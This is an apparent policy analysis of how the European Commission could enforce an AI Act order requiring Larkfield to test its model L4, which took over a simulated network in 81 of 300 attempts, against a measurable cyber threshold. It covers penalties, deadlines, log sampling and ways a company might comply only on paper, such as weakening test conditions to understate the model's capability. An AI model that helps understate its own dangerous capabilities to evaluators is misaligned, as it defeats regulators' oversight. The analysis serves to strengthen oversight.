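> L4 took over a simulated company network in 81 of 300 attempts. Larkfield's framework has no rule for deciding whether such a result crosses its cyber threshold. Larkfield released L4 without the access controls that the framework requires above that threshold.

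Each sentence is based on a document or a test log. The order also needs a page explaining why the simulated network resembles real ones, since Larkfield will challenge that point first.

Larkfield's omission is easy to make. METR's sample framework also describes its cyber tier in words, as a model that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" of a certain sophistication, but it includes separate wording for the evaluations. A company that copied only the description would make the same omission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define measurable tiers in advance, because otherwise they can adjust their risk tolerance just before a release.

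### The legal basis

The order should rely on Article 93(1)(b), and the office's evaluation of L4 provides the basis for doing so. Point (a) does not cover Article 55, although it looks simpler.

The Commission could argue for a wider reading by citing a recital, part of the Act's introductory explanation. The recital, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, states that "compliance with the obligations should be enforceable" through requests for measures, without excluding any obligation. But a recital can't override the wording of an article, and this one also links mitigation measures to "identified systemic risks", so it supports point (b) better than it supports a wider reading.

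According to the finding, Larkfield has already promised access controls, and the test determines whether they apply to L4. This answers the objection Larkfield will raise, that a test is paperwork and doesn't mitigate anything.

### The act required

The central clause could take either of these forms.

| Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|
| Larkfield shall, without undue delay, take appropriate measures to ensure that its framework reliably identifies models that cross the cyber threshold, and shall apply adequate safeguards to such models. | By 23 April 2027, Larkfield shall add a test for the cyber threshold to its framework and apply it to L4 and every model it builds from L4's weights. The test shall consist of at least 300 attempts, with networks, tools and time limits at least as favourable to the model as those in Annex 1. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts or more crosses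 the threshold. Within 14 days of that result, Larkfield shall limit access to the model to vetted customers. |

Annex 1 describes the set-up the AI Office used in its own evaluation.

Larkfield could respond to the weak clause by adding one sentence to its framework: "Our experts assess every model against the threshold using state-of-the-art methods." The Commission would then need experts to show that this was not "appropriate". The same problem defeated the FTC's order against LabMD. Under the strong clause, officials could check compliance by counting the attempts and the successes.

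The Commission can use the evaluation to justify the 20% threshold. It has shown that a model with a success rate of about 27% is a serious concern, and 20% is just below the lower end of the confidence interval, which is 22%. A model as capable as L4 would score fewer than 60 successes in 300 (20%) only about three times in 1,000, so it is unlikely to pass by luck. A 5% threshold would be harder to defend because the Commission has no evidence about such a weak model.

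A careful drafter would let Larkfield use a different test if it shows by 2 April that the test would also identify L4. Larkfield would then find it harder to argue later that the order was disproportionate because a milder or cheaper method existed, and the supervisor would give up very little.

### The deliverable and the date

Larkfield has to send the new text of its framework and a log of every attempt, including discarded ones, with a one-line result for each. It also has to name the executive who confirms that the log is complete. The Omnibus amendments on EUR-Lex let the AI Office order companies to retain data about the AI systems it supervises. The office has no such express power for models, so the order should require Larkfield to keep the raw logs until the office has finished checking them.

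On the same day, the Commission should also request the same logs under Article 91, so that a doctored log is a separate ground for a fine. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as Article 91 requests, and a court might not extend that clause to documents a company sends in reply to a measure.

The Commission adopts the order on 8 March 2027. A calendar date is a better deadline than "within six weeks", because under the European Commission's implementing regulation a period begins on the working day after the event that triggers it, and lawyers could dispute when that was. The regulation also counts a document as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, and a file that won't open may not count. If Larkfield uploads its files late on Friday 23 April, the day of the deadline, and an official acknowledges them on Monday, Larkfield is technically late. An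 automatic acknowledgement avoids this problem.

The deadline must also be feasible. The tests take up to 900 hours if Larkfield runs the attempts one at a time. If it runs twenty at a time, they take up to 45 hours, which leaves most of the six and a half weeks for writing the test and checking the results.

### The test of compliance, and who applies it

Officials need to answer three questions:

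1. Does the framework in force contain the test?
2. Do the logs show at least 300 attempts under the conditions in Annex 1?
3. If L4 succeeded 60 times or more, can an ordinary customer still use it two weeks later?

An official can answer the third question by trying to buy access to the model. The second requires some judgement, because Larkfield may use different networks and argue that they are just as favourable to the model. The AI Office should therefore promise a decision with reasons within a fixed time, such as 20 working days, so that Larkfield knows whether it is in breach.

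An independent expert can repeat Larkfield's test, but the Commission should make the decision itself rather than leave it to an outside monitor paid for by Larkfield. The Commission's 2004 competition decision against Microsoft provided for a similar monitor, a trustee with independent access to the company's staff, documents and source code, at Microsoft's expense. The EU's General Court annulled that part of the decision in 2007 because the Commission had no power to delegate its investigation in this way or to make Microsoft pay for it. The Omnibus lets the AI Office reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but Articles 93 and 101 contain nothing similar for models.

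If the logs do not settle the matter, the office can evaluate L4 again under Article 92. The *Code* supports repeated checks because its signatories recognise in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that they need to assess continuously whether their safeguards work.

### The consequence

If Larkfield intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to €600 million, or 3% of its turnover.

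EU law does not allow daily penalties against model providers. The European Commission's *Article 101* authorises only fines, and the Omnibus introduced daily penalties only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

Larkfield's chatbot is one of those systems. The AI Office could therefore use daily penalties to enforce an order about the chatbot, such as one on labelling AI-generated images, but not to make Larkfield test L4 under Article 55.

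To see what the missing power would be worth, apply the European Central Bank's formula to Larkfield:

5% × (€20 billion ÷ 365) = about €2.74 million a day

After 75 days, the length of Crédit Agricole's breach, the maximum would be about €205 million. The table compares the limits under three sets of rules. The middle column leaves out the separate fine that the AI Office could impose on Larkfield over an AI system.

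| Time in breach | AI Act, models | AI Act, AI systems | ECB's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Fine of up to €600 million | €2.74 million | €2.74 million |
| 75 days | Fine of up to €600 million | €205 million | €205 million |
| 6 months | Fine of up to €600 million | About €500 million | About €500 million |
| 1 year | Fine of up to €600 million | €1 billion | No further increase |

For the first seven months, the maximum fine is higher than the maximum total of daily penalties, so the Commission still has leverage. But Larkfield can see a daily penalty grow with each day of delay, whereas it can't calculate how much another day would add to a fine.

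The maximum penalty also overstates the pressure. The rate ESG Book estimates for Crédit Agricole is about a fiftieth of the maximum. At that rate, 75 days of penalties would cost Larkfield around €4 million, less than two hours' turnover.

The Commission can create some daily pressure by including a temporary restriction in the order. Until Larkfield has applied the test, it could offer L4 in the EU only with the model's access to hacking tools switched off. If customers who need those tools bring in €1 million a day, Larkfield loses that amount every day until it complies, without any penalty decision. The restriction must follow from the risk found in the evaluation and end when Larkfield complies. If the Commission chose it because it was expensive for Larkfield, a court would probably treat it as a disguised penalty. Larkfield could also ignore the restriction, and the Commission would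 then have to resort to a fine.

### When the company complies only on paper

On 23 April, Larkfield submits a test that meets every formal condition, with 31 successes in 300 attempts, or 10%. The AI Office had measured 27% on the same model. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so officials read the logs and find that Larkfield gave L4 a password-cracking tool, as Annex 1 required, but no permission to run it.

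In 2021 the Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps in the Netherlands use other payment systems. Apple announced changes in January 2022, but it required developers who wanted to use another system to build a separate app for the Dutch market. The authority decided that this did not satisfy the order and charged Apple €5 million a week until the penalties reached their limit of €50 million. It accepted revised terms only in June, after the penalties had ended.

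The order against Larkfield requires conditions "at least as favourable to the model", so the Commission can fine Larkfield for failing to carry out the measure if the conditions are less favourable. The ECB similarly counted days of non-compliance until Crédit Agricole's assessment was good enough.

If the Commission has closed its proceedings by the time it discovers the problem, it can reopen them because the measures were ineffective. (Here the implementing regulation refers to measures requested under Article 93(3), which is about commitments. Measures come under Article 93(1). Larkfield's lawyers would presumably notice.)

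### When the company changes its framework

Suppose Larkfield applies the test properly, restricts L4, and then publishes a new framework in June that replaces the cyber threshold with a category called "severe societal disruption", again without a test. A revision soon after an order is a warning sign if it removes or renames the clause the order concerned. It may still be innocent, because companies also rewrite their frameworks for other reasons. Anthropic's 2026 revision, for example, dropped its unilateral pause commitments although the company was not under any order.

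Meta's advertising in Europe shows how a company can respond to a ruling by changing its legal justification and continuing the conduct. In a decision announced in January 2023, the Irish data protection authority ruled that Meta could not rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising. In April Meta switched to another legal basis, its "legitimate interests", and continued most of the advertising. Norway's authority banned the practice that summer and charged Meta one million kroner a day, nearly €90,000. In October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area and applied it to advertising that relied on either legal basis.

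The Irish ruling left Meta room to find a new justification, while the later ban applied to what Meta did with people's data. The order against Larkfield should likewise apply to its conduct, by requiring the test and the access controls directly, so that they bind Larkfield until the Commission lifts them, whatever the framework contains. If the order only required Larkfield to "follow its framework", Larkfield could escape the obligation by editing the document.

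### When a newer model takes over

In July Larkfield releases L5, which it has trained from scratch. The order covers models built from L4's weights, so it does not cover L5. Officials should ask for usage figures every month, because these could show customers moving from L4 to a model that nobody has tested under the order.

In 2009 Microsoft made a binding commitment to show European Windows users a screen that let them choose a web browser. An update to Windows 7 left the screen out, even though the commitment was clear and covered the updated version too. About 15 million users didn't see the screen between May 2011 and July 2012. The European Commission did nothing about the missing safeguard during those 14 months, then fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013.

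A court might not allow the order to cover "all future models", because nobody has evaluated them. Putting any clause on future models in a separate article would be safer, because a court could then annul that clause and leave the rest of the order in force. A commitment would be better still, because Larkfield can promise to test every model it releases.

If neither is available, the office has to evaluate L5. The second evaluation should be much quicker, since the networks and the scoring method already exist. Once the test is in Larkfield's published framework and applies to all its models, releasing L5 without running the test would also violate the framework, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53. The penalty would be small for Larkfield, but the violation would be easy to prove.

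### When the company leaves the market

Larkfield might withdraw L4 from the EU instead of testing it, which is sometimes a success. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a TikTok feature that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok hadn't assessed the risk of addiction before launching it. TikTok suspended the feature within days. It also committed to withdraw the feature permanently and not to launch another programme that would get around the withdrawal, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August.

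Larkfield's order needs the second half of that commitment. The order should state that if L4 returns to the EU under any name, the duties apply again before the first sale. The Commission can still fine Larkfield for the earlier months.

A withdrawal may also be incomplete, so officials should check whether European customers can still reach L4 through a cloud company or another firm's app. Even a complete withdrawal would not stop a criminal outside Europe from using L4 against a European hospital. The AI Act provides no good remedy for that, because the Commission's strongest measure is to keep the model off the EU market.

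Collecting money from a company with no presence in the regulator's jurisdiction is difficult too. In October 2022 the French data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million. It also ordered the company to stop collecting photographs of people in France and delete those it had within two months, or pay €100,000 for each day it was late. In 2023 the authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. Clearview maintained that it had no office or customers in the EU, and it isn't known to have paid. Larkfield would find it harder to ignore such penalties because it has billions in revenue, presumably some of it in Europe.

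### When the supervisor can't judge the reply

Suppose Larkfield sends 300 logs, each with several thousand commands, and three officials have to read them alongside their other work. If they can't keep up, the signs would be that the AI Office misses its 20-day deadline or asks Larkfield for explanations that are already in the files.

The Commission had this problem with Microsoft. Its 2004 decision required the company to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. Microsoft delivered thousands of pages. The Commission needed a computer scientist to tell it whether a programmer could use them, and he concluded that they were unusable in that form. In July 2006, more than two years after the decision, the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days.

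Officials can check a random sample of the logs instead of reading them all. If Larkfield has recorded 30 of its 300 attempts wrongly, a sample of 30 logs has about a 96% chance of including at least one error. The office can then demand an explanation, examine more logs, or ask an expert from the Scientific Panel to repeat part of the test. Sampling is much less likely to catch a few well-chosen errors. If only three entries were false, the same sample would miss all of them about 73% of the time. So if the result is close to 60 successes, officials should check every attempt that Larkfield counted as a failure.

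The Omnibus now requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the clause guarantees no particular sum. Before the Commission adopts an order, the office should test whether its staff can reach a decision on a mock reply in 20 days. If they can't, it should ask Larkfield for less.
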